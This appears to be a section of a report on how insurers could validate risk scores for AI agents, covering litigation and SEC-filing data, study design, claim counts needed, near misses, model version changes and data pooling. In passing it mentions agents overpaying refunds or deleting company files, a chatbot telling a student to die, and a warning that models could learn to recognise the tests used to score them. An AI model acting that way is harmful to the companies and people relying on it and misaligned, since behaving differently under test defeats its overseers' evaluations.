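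Court opinions would be a poor test of an agent's risk score even if they covered every kind of harm. Of the opinions outside the legal-proceedings category, 39.8% describe the AI system only as "AI". The search also misses state courts and any opinion that mentions only "an algorithm". Many opinions decide whether a case may continue, not whether the AI system caused the harm.

Companies that use AI rather than develop it may still be rare in these records. They barely appear in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits that Sellers (2026) covers in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. But the lawyers Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026) write in *AI Litigation Roundup* that the current wave of lawsuits increasingly centres on such companies.

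Both statements can be true, because one describes all lawsuits to date and the other describes the recent trend. For example, if companies using AI were defendants in 5 of the first 200 lawsuits and 15 of the next 49, their share of new cases would have risen from 2.5% to 31%, but they would still account for only 8% of all cases. An insurer that set prices using the overall share would react too slowly to the increase.

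*Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that the number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025. But Trout and colleagues found that companies' spending on access to models grew faster than lawsuits from 2023 to 2025.

Shareholder lawsuits over AI rose from seven in 2023 to 16 in 2025, and investors filed 22 in the first eight months of 2026. Hinton attributes the 2026 figure to a different source, so a change in definition may explain some of the rise. Many of these cases concern "AI washing", in which a company overstates what its AI can do, so a lawsuit doesn't necessarily mean that an AI agent malfunctioned.

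### Sums demanded and sums paid

Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* lists a $110 million defamation lawsuit against Google alongside Arup's £20 million loss and the discount that Air Canada had to honour. A solar company demanded the $110 million after Google's AI search summary wrongly said that a state attorney general was suing the company. The other two losses actually happened, so an analyst who put all three in one severity model would mix demands with losses.

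Both the damages plaintiffs demand and the judgments made public can be much larger than the average payment per lawsuit. Suppose ten people each sue for $10 million. Courts dismiss seven of the cases, two settle confidentially for $250,000 each, and one ends in a judgment of $2.5 million. The defendants pay $3 million in total, which is 3% of what the plaintiffs demanded and an average of $300,000 per lawsuit. A public database that recorded only the judgment would show an average of $2.5 million, more than eight times the actual average.

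The $300,000 also excludes defence costs. If each defence costs $200,000, the ten cases add $2 million, including $1.4 million for the seven that the defendants won. An insurer that pays these costs would record losses in all ten cases, while a list of judgments would show only one.

Lawsuits also take years. If an agent harms someone in 2026 and the case settles in 2029, an analyst who stops counting at the end of 2027 should mark the case as unresolved or estimate its final cost from older cases, rather than record a loss of zero.

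### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* tests whether these disclosures match the harm that AI systems cause. The researchers sorted AI incidents and the risks companies disclosed into the same 24 types, then checked what the companies disclosed before and after each of 1,901 incidents.

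| Type of risk disclosed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Incidents rarely changed what companies said. Only 1% led to a revision that mentioned the specific incident, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their filings.

Disclosure depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

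The matching criteria were fairly lenient, which favored the companies. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a sentence about the company's AI in general, so a vague warning that AI may make mistakes could match many different failures. Even when the researchers counted a warning about any AI harm, 26% of incidents had no matching warning.

An AI risk warning in a company's filing is also a weak sign that the company is riskier than others, because most large companies now give one. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. In cyber security, companies' risk warnings were once associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to give warnings regardless of their exposure.

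The analysis covers only 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents the researchers collected, because the rest had no suitable filings before and after them. An incident at a private company like PocketOS would be left out. The incidents also came from public databases, so failures that stayed inside a company weren't counted. Companies may therefore report less than 2% of their failures to investors.

Another reason filings contain little about ordinary losses is that companies have no duty to disclose amounts too small to matter to investors, such as a duplicate payment of $42,000 at a company with billions in revenue. The study looked mainly at risk warnings, which describe what might happen. Money set aside for a large AI lawsuit is more likely to appear in the notes to a company's accounts.

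### Where the records disagree

| | Claims | Lawsuits | Company filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Those that a policy covers | Those that the law recognises and someone can afford to pursue | Those that matter to investors |
| Companies | Policyholders, including small private companies | Companies that someone considers worth suing | Companies registered with the SEC |
| Amounts | Payments after deductibles and limits, usually confidential | Sums demanded, and some judgments | Rarely any in risk warnings |

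The AI risks that seem to matter most differ between insurance claims, lawsuits and company filings. Intellectual property is the largest topic in the federal opinions, shareholder claims are among the most visible AI losses in insurance, and system failures are the risk that filings cover best. An insurer that weighted its score by the number of lawsuits would weight copyright heavily, even though copyright hardly applies to an agent that issues refunds.

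Lawsuits also miss some losses to companies that use AI, which insurance claims can include. When the retailer's agent overpays a customer, the retailer bears the loss and the customer has no reason to sue. A company also bears the loss when its agent deletes the company's files. These losses can appear in claims if the company has suitable cover, but they reach court only if the company sues a supplier or an insurer, or if someone else is harmed too. Few of these companies appear in lawsuits, but that is weak evidence that their agents cause little damage.

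## Designing a validation study for agent risk scores

Existing claims records usually lack the risk score, the agent's version and the deployments that had no losses, because they were not designed to test a score. An insurer can avoid these gaps by planning the study before the losses happen. One large insurer could run the study alone, but a group of insurers is more realistic because few cover enough agents.

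### Before the policy year starts

The insurer first defines the deployment. Xu and colleagues argue that insurers should cover an agent in a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions, because an unrestricted agent doesn't build up a comparable history. Hundreds of retailers share the role "issues refunds for an online shop", but "helps the staff" is too vague to identify similar deployments.

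The study needs to define the harm just as exactly. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template based on how doctors frame clinical questions. It specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. The retailer's insurer might ask, "Among shops whose agents can pay refunds, how many lose more than $1,000 to a single agent error in a year?" This definition would include an $8,910 overpayment but not a rude reply.

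On the first day of cover, the insurer records the score and everything it depends on.

| Record | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Score and prediction | Second-safest band, 1% chance of a claim in a year |
| Version | Model, instructions and tools, with the date of each |
| Permissions | Can refund up to $10,000 |
| Controls | A clerk approves refunds above $500 |
| Expected use | 400,000 conversations and 20,000 refunds |

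The insurer then locks the predictions by giving a dated copy of them, along with the analysis plan, to a neutral party such as an auditor. The plan fixes the score bands, the tests, the date of the analysis and the rule for losses with several causes. Otherwise an analyst could divide the scores in several ways and report only the one that worked. Five unrelated attempts would raise the chance of a false success from 5% to 23%.

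### One form for losses, near misses and quiet quarters

Every customer fills in the same form each quarter, even if nothing went wrong. Trout and colleagues say an incident record should include the model and version, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the root cause, the dates and any logs. A validator would also want to know which control stopped a near miss, whether the customer made a claim, and whether other customers had the same failure at the same time.

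Cyber insurance has precedents for a common form. Carrier Management (2018) reports that ACORD, which sets data standards for insurers, released a shared set of questions for data breach cover, which it developed with the insurer Beazley and the broker Aon. Agreeing on the form early helps because even departments of the same insurer may collect data differently (American Academy of Actuaries, 2024).

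A form that lists no incidents doesn't prove that none occurred. *Why a clean incident history is a poor proxy for cyber readiness* (Rosanes, 2026) argues that a clean record may reflect how well a company monitors its systems more than how safe they are. Auditors should therefore check a random sample of tasks at deployments with and without reported incidents.

Claims need a similar check. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes research on insurers' filings with US regulators, which found that most of the market neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI losses. Asking on every claim form whether an AI agent was involved would help to find losses under these silent policies. The people who classify the answers shouldn't see the risk scores, because they may be quicker to blame an agent that scored badly.

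The insurer then has to wait for late claims. The plan could set a first analysis 12 months after the policy year ends and a second at 24 months, each including an estimate of the claims still to come.

The final analysis tests the ranking, level and tail predictions separately, because a single overall pass mark could hide a bad tail estimate behind a good ranking. It tests ranking by comparing claim rates between score bands among customers of similar size and sector. It tests level by dividing observed claims by predicted claims in each band. It tests the tail by counting losses above a high amount chosen in advance and using a proper scoring rule to compare the forecast with a simpler one.

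### How many claims a study needs

Suppose the insurer divides its deployments into two equal groups, one with high scores and one with low scores, and wants to detect a doubled claim rate. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of finding one that does (the power). A standard approximation gives the number of claims it needs in both groups together:

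claims needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (natural logarithm of the rate ratio)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a ratio of 2, the formula gives about 66 claims, and the insurer would expect 44 in the riskier group and 22 in the safer one. The deployment-years in the table depend on the average claim rate across both groups.

| Riskier group's rate ÷ safer group's rate | Claims needed | Deployment-years at 1% a year | Deployment-years at 5% a year |
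|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 2,600 | 520 |
| 2 | 66 | 6,600 | 1,320 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 19,100 | 3,820 |
| 1.25 | 630 | 63,000 | 12,600 |

If 1% of AI agents produce a claim each year, an insurer covering 1,000 of them would need nearly seven years to collect 66 claims. Ten such insurers pooling their data would need about eight months, plus time for late reports to arrive.

These are minimum numbers. If only a tenth of deployments have high scores, the study needs nearly twice as many claims to detect a doubled rate. The claims also have to be independent. If one faulty model update causes 40 of the 66 claims, the study has only 27 separate causes, about enough to detect a threefold difference.

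Srivastava and Sah set a much higher target for their own proposed study. They want more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, for a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need only about 35 incidents for the same chance, but their study would cover industries from finance to healthcare and have to account for many differences between them. They also want experts to rate each system's automation, with close agreement between raters, instead of relying on keyword searches of descriptions.

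Testing whether a score predicts the right claim rate takes more data than detecting a doubled rate. With 66 claims, the true rate could be about 25% above or below the observed rate. Reducing that margin to 10% takes about 385 claims, or 38,500 deployment-years at a claim rate of 1% per year.

For the tail, suppose the score predicts one loss above $1 million per 1,000 deployment-years. Over 6,600 deployment-years, it predicts 6.6 such losses, and an observed count from 2 to 12 would be compatible with that prediction. The study would detect the error about 96% of the time if the true rate were three times the predicted rate, but only slightly more than half the time if it were twice the predicted rate.

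### What near misses can add

Counting less serious events can shorten the wait. An insurer with 1,000 agents might see 10 claims a year, 100 losses too small to claim for and 1,000 near misses. It would collect 66 small losses in eight months and 66 near misses in less than four weeks, although many of the near misses might come from the same few agents.

The shortcut assumes that near misses and small losses have the same causes as large losses, and that controls stop a similar share of failures everywhere. Neither is certain. An agent that often misreads order numbers isn't necessarily more likely to delete a customer database. Controls can also reverse a ranking:

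| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a year | 100 | 20 |
| Share that controls stop | 99% | 90% |
| Near misses | 99 | 18 |
| Losses | 1 | 2 |

Agent A has more than five times as many near misses but half as many losses. The insurer could correct for this by planting known errors, measuring the share that each customer's controls stop, and combining that share with the number of failures.

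The insurer can also test directly whether near misses are a good stand-in for losses. If they are, deployments with more near misses of one kind in the first half of the year should have more losses of the same kind in the second half. Until the insurer has checked this, it can't assume that a score that predicts near misses also predicts losses.

### Agents that change during the policy year

On 1 April, the retailer moves its agent to a new model, which raises the predicted claim rate from 1% to 3% a year. The right prediction for the calendar year is 2.5%, based on three months at 1% and nine at 3%. An analyst who used only the January score would expect 1% and might mistake the effect of the model change for an error in the score.

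Version-dated scores are the most direct remedy. The customer gets a new score after every major change, and each incident counts against the version running when it happened. Trout and colleagues suggest repeating technical tests about every quarter, and they expect model providers to be able to tell insurers which version a customer uses. However, each version may not run long enough to produce any claims.

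Time weighting combines the versions but gives older data less influence. With a half-life of six months, a claim from a year ago counts a quarter as much as one from today. However long an insurer collects data, the weighted record provides no more evidence than about 17 months of equally weighted data. An insurer with 10 claims a year would never have the equivalent of more than about 14 equally weighted claims, and it would need about 46 claims a year to reach 66.

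Continuous updating adjusts the score's prediction as claims arrive. Suppose the insurer predicts a rate of 1% and gives this prediction the weight of 1,000 deployment-years, or 10 claims. The next quarter has 8 claims in 250 deployment-years, so the new estimate is 18 ÷ 1,250, or 1.44%. If the insurer first halves the weight of the old evidence, the estimate is 13 ÷ 750, or 1.73%. The second method responds faster to a real change in the rate, but also reacts more to chance variation. In either case, the insurer must lock each prediction before the quarter that tests it, or it may test the score on claims already used to update it.

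An insurer should first record when each agent changes version, because it can add time weights or updates later but may not be able to reconstruct those dates. If it uses a half-life, it should choose one before seeing the results.

### When a high score prevents the loss

When an insurer acts on a risk score, it can hide the evidence that the score works. Suppose an insurer correctly predicts claim rates of 8% for high-scoring agents and 4% for low-scoring ones. It then requires all customers with high-scoring agents to add human approval for large payments, which halves their claim rate to 4%. The two groups now have the same claim rate, so the score appears worthless.

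The insurer should therefore record two predictions for each high-scoring agent, one with the new control and one without it. If every such customer adopts the control at once, nobody can check the prediction without it. To avoid this, the insurer can stagger the start by randomly choosing half of these customers to add human approval in January and having the rest add it in July. Until July, the insurer can test the score by comparing the waiting group with low-scoring customers, and test the control by comparing the two high-scoring groups.

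At these claim rates, the study would need about 2,200 high-scoring deployments over the six months to detect the control's effect. It could detect the effect sooner by counting wrong payments.

An insurer may object to leaving a known danger in place for six months, which is a good reason not to delay controls that protect people from injury. For financial losses, visiting customers in a random order is easier to defend when the insurer's engineers can't visit everyone in January. Customers could have a lower policy limit while they wait.

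Where randomising isn't possible, Srivastava and Sah suggest using rules that take effect at different times in different places. Suppose wrong refunds fall from 40 to 22 per 10,000 in a region that introduces human approval, and from 38 to 32 in a region that hasn't yet done so. The second region's fall of 6 suggests something else, perhaps a better model, also reduced wrong refunds. Human approval would then account for about 12 of the first region's fall of 18. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

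They also suggest comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off. If controls start at a score of 70, customers with scores of 69 and 71 should otherwise have similar risks. But the comparison gives little information about a customer with a score of 95, and it fails if customers can nudge their scores below the cut-off.

### Applicants who were turned away

An insurer can learn what would have happened to the applicants it rejects by accepting a few of them at random. Suppose 1,000 applicants have scores that would normally lead to rejection, and the insurer accepts 100 of them, limiting each to one claim of at most $50,000. If 10 make a claim, the claim rate for all 1,000 would probably be between about 5% and 18% on the same terms. The insurer would pay at most $500,000 for the 10 claims, and premiums would cover part of that.

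A group of insurers can study rejected applicants more cheaply than by accepting some at random, because one member may insure a company that another has rejected. If both use the same customer identifier, the group can track that company's incidents and losses. An insurer could also offer rejected applicants free test results in return for quarterly incident forms. Applicants who agree may be better run than those who refuse, so random acceptance gives stronger evidence.

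### Whether loss data can keep up

Trout and colleagues argue that actuarial models will always lag behind AI agents. Claims can take a year or more to influence underwriting, and by then many of the lessons will be out of date. They prefer frequent tests of the current system, supplemented by loss data.

A test result is only a guess about losses until someone compares it with actual losses. OpenAI's forecast for one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times too low, and the company discovered this only by checking real conversations. Trout and colleagues' plan depends on similar checks. They expect an early, labour-intensive period of audits to show which tests predict best and which controls reduce losses, and answering either question requires data on outcomes.

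Old losses can be good evidence about a testing method, even though they are a poor guide to the price of a new agent. For example, testers might predict the number of claims each quarter for two years, and the observed number might stay between 0.8 and 1.3 times the prediction. Most agents would change models during that time, so the method would have worked on each new generation, even if none of the original agents were still running. With about 100 claims a quarter, chance alone would often move the ratio by 10% and sometimes by 20%.

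Trout and colleagues put the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use at about 8 months for agents, compared with about 10 years for cars. The shorter cycle makes data go stale quickly, but it also gives validators a new generation of agents to test much sooner. Validators would have to keep testing, since a method that worked for two years could fail once models learned to recognise its tests.

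### Who holds the data

No single organisation has everything the study needs.

| Holder | What it has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Company using the agent | Logs, near misses and uninsured losses | Other companies' results |
| Model provider | Model version, usage and tool calls | What a mistake cost |
| Insurer | Policy terms and payments | Failures that led to no claim |
| Maker of the score | Scores and test results | What happened afterwards |

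Insurers are the natural organisers of a validation study because they already have contracts with many companies and can make reporting a condition of cover. But Trout and colleagues observe that insurers tend to keep loss data to themselves in new markets, where it can give them a pricing advantage. Trout and colleagues think this advantage will be short-lived for AI because the data loses value within months.

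According to Trout and colleagues, US antitrust law doesn't prevent insurers from pooling claims data, because of the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Insurers couldn't necessarily use the pool to agree on prices, though, and other countries have their own rules. Trout and colleagues would prefer reinsurers, industry bodies or regulators to organize the work, so that competitors don't have to negotiate it among themselves.

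### What has made pooling work

Insurance Journal's *7 Major Cyber Insurers Form Company to Coordinate Cyber Analysis, Risk Mitigation* (2021) reports that seven insurers, including AIG, Chubb and Travelers, founded CyberAcuView to combine their cyber data under strict antitrust review. Members receive analysis of the combined data. Insurers had been selling cyber cover for decades by then, so a similar pool for AI data, if started now, would begin much earlier in its market's development.

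Another pool, described in Verisk's *Cyber Data Exchange* (2020), discourages free riding by showing members summaries only of the types of data they report themselves. It collects policy limits and premiums, along with several dates and the amounts paid for each claim. Verisk's *Strength in Numbers* reports that the pool holds over 100,000 policies and over 1,000 claims. If each policy had a risk score, 1,000 claims would be enough to detect a difference of about 20% in claim rates between two groups of equal size.

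The best-known success comes from anaesthesia. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists created the Closed Claims Project, which studies confidential files on settled claims and turns the findings into safety advice. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who followed the advice received premium reductions of 15–25%. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims for death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. The project probably accounts for only part of these declines, because drugs and equipment also improved. Both sides had a clear reason to take part, since insurers wanted fewer claims and doctors wanted lower premiums.

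The project didn't need a score or a count of uneventful operations to look for ways to prevent harm, but a validation study needs both. Other medical claims datasets can also easily lack essential information. The US record of malpractice payments excludes claims closed without payment and doesn't count operations, so *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* couldn't calculate how often surgical errors occur. *Trends and Developments in Medical Liability Claims in The Netherlands* covers every claim submitted to two insurers over 15 years, but not those that hospitals handled themselves because of their deductibles. For *The Incidence and Nature of Malpractice Claims against Dentists for Orthodontic Treatment*, a study of Israeli dentists, the insurer objected to including payments.

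Confidentiality can also remove details a test needs. A large US data pool gave researchers only combined figures, so *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* couldn't examine individual cases or follow trends. If a pool removes the link between each score and its outcome, nobody can restore it later.

Insurers can share data that links scores to claims without identifying their customers. Each insurer groups its customers by score band, size and sector, then sends the organiser only the deployment-years, predicted claims and observed claims for each group. Customer names and logs stay with the insurer. The organiser adds up matching groups across insurers and tests whether higher risk scores go with higher claim rates and whether predicted claims match observed claims. A group of only one or two customers could reveal who they are, so the insurer should merge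 it with another group.

Customers may still hide their near misses. Panda and colleagues describe a cyber insurer that refused to pay a claim because the customer's application had misrepresented its software updates. A company that fears the same treatment won't volunteer that its clerk stopped checking refunds. The insurer could promise not to use study data to reject a claim or raise that customer's premium, but a court could still demand the data in a lawsuit. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information because courts could demand it.

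They recommend an anonymous reporting scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation, but doubt that voluntary reporting will be enough for near misses that could harm a company's reputation. Regulators can require at least the basic totals. US insurers have had to report their cyber claim counts and premiums, as NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) explains. A similar requirement for AI cover would help show whether a voluntary pool of reports was representative.

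### The minimum evidence for each prediction

The three kinds of prediction need different amounts of evidence, so an insurer may be able to support one years before the others.

| Prediction | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking: "A is riskier than B" | Scores locked in advance, similar reporting in every band, and about 66 independent claims to detect a doubled rate between equal groups of similar size and sector |
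| Level: "2% will have a claim" | Full counts of claims and deployments, an allowance for late reports, and about 100 claims for a 20% margin of error or 385 for a 10% margin |
| Tail: "0.5% will lose more than $10 million in a year" | At least 2,000 deployment-years, enough to expect ten such losses, with mostly separate causes |

Evidence for the ranking and the level should include at least one period after a major model change. The margins of error for the level apply to the whole group of deployments, so an insurer that wants the same precision in each of five bands needs as many claims in each band as it would need for the whole group.

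Even when ten losses are expected, the test of the tail is rough, since any count from 4 to 17 would be compatible with the prediction. No study of practical length can test an estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss for the whole insurer, because thousands of agents that share a model may fail together. Mengesha and colleagues treat "we can't estimate this" as a valid finding when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. An insurer in that position should present its worst case as a scenario without a return period, and keep its total exposure to any one model provider within what it could afford to pay.
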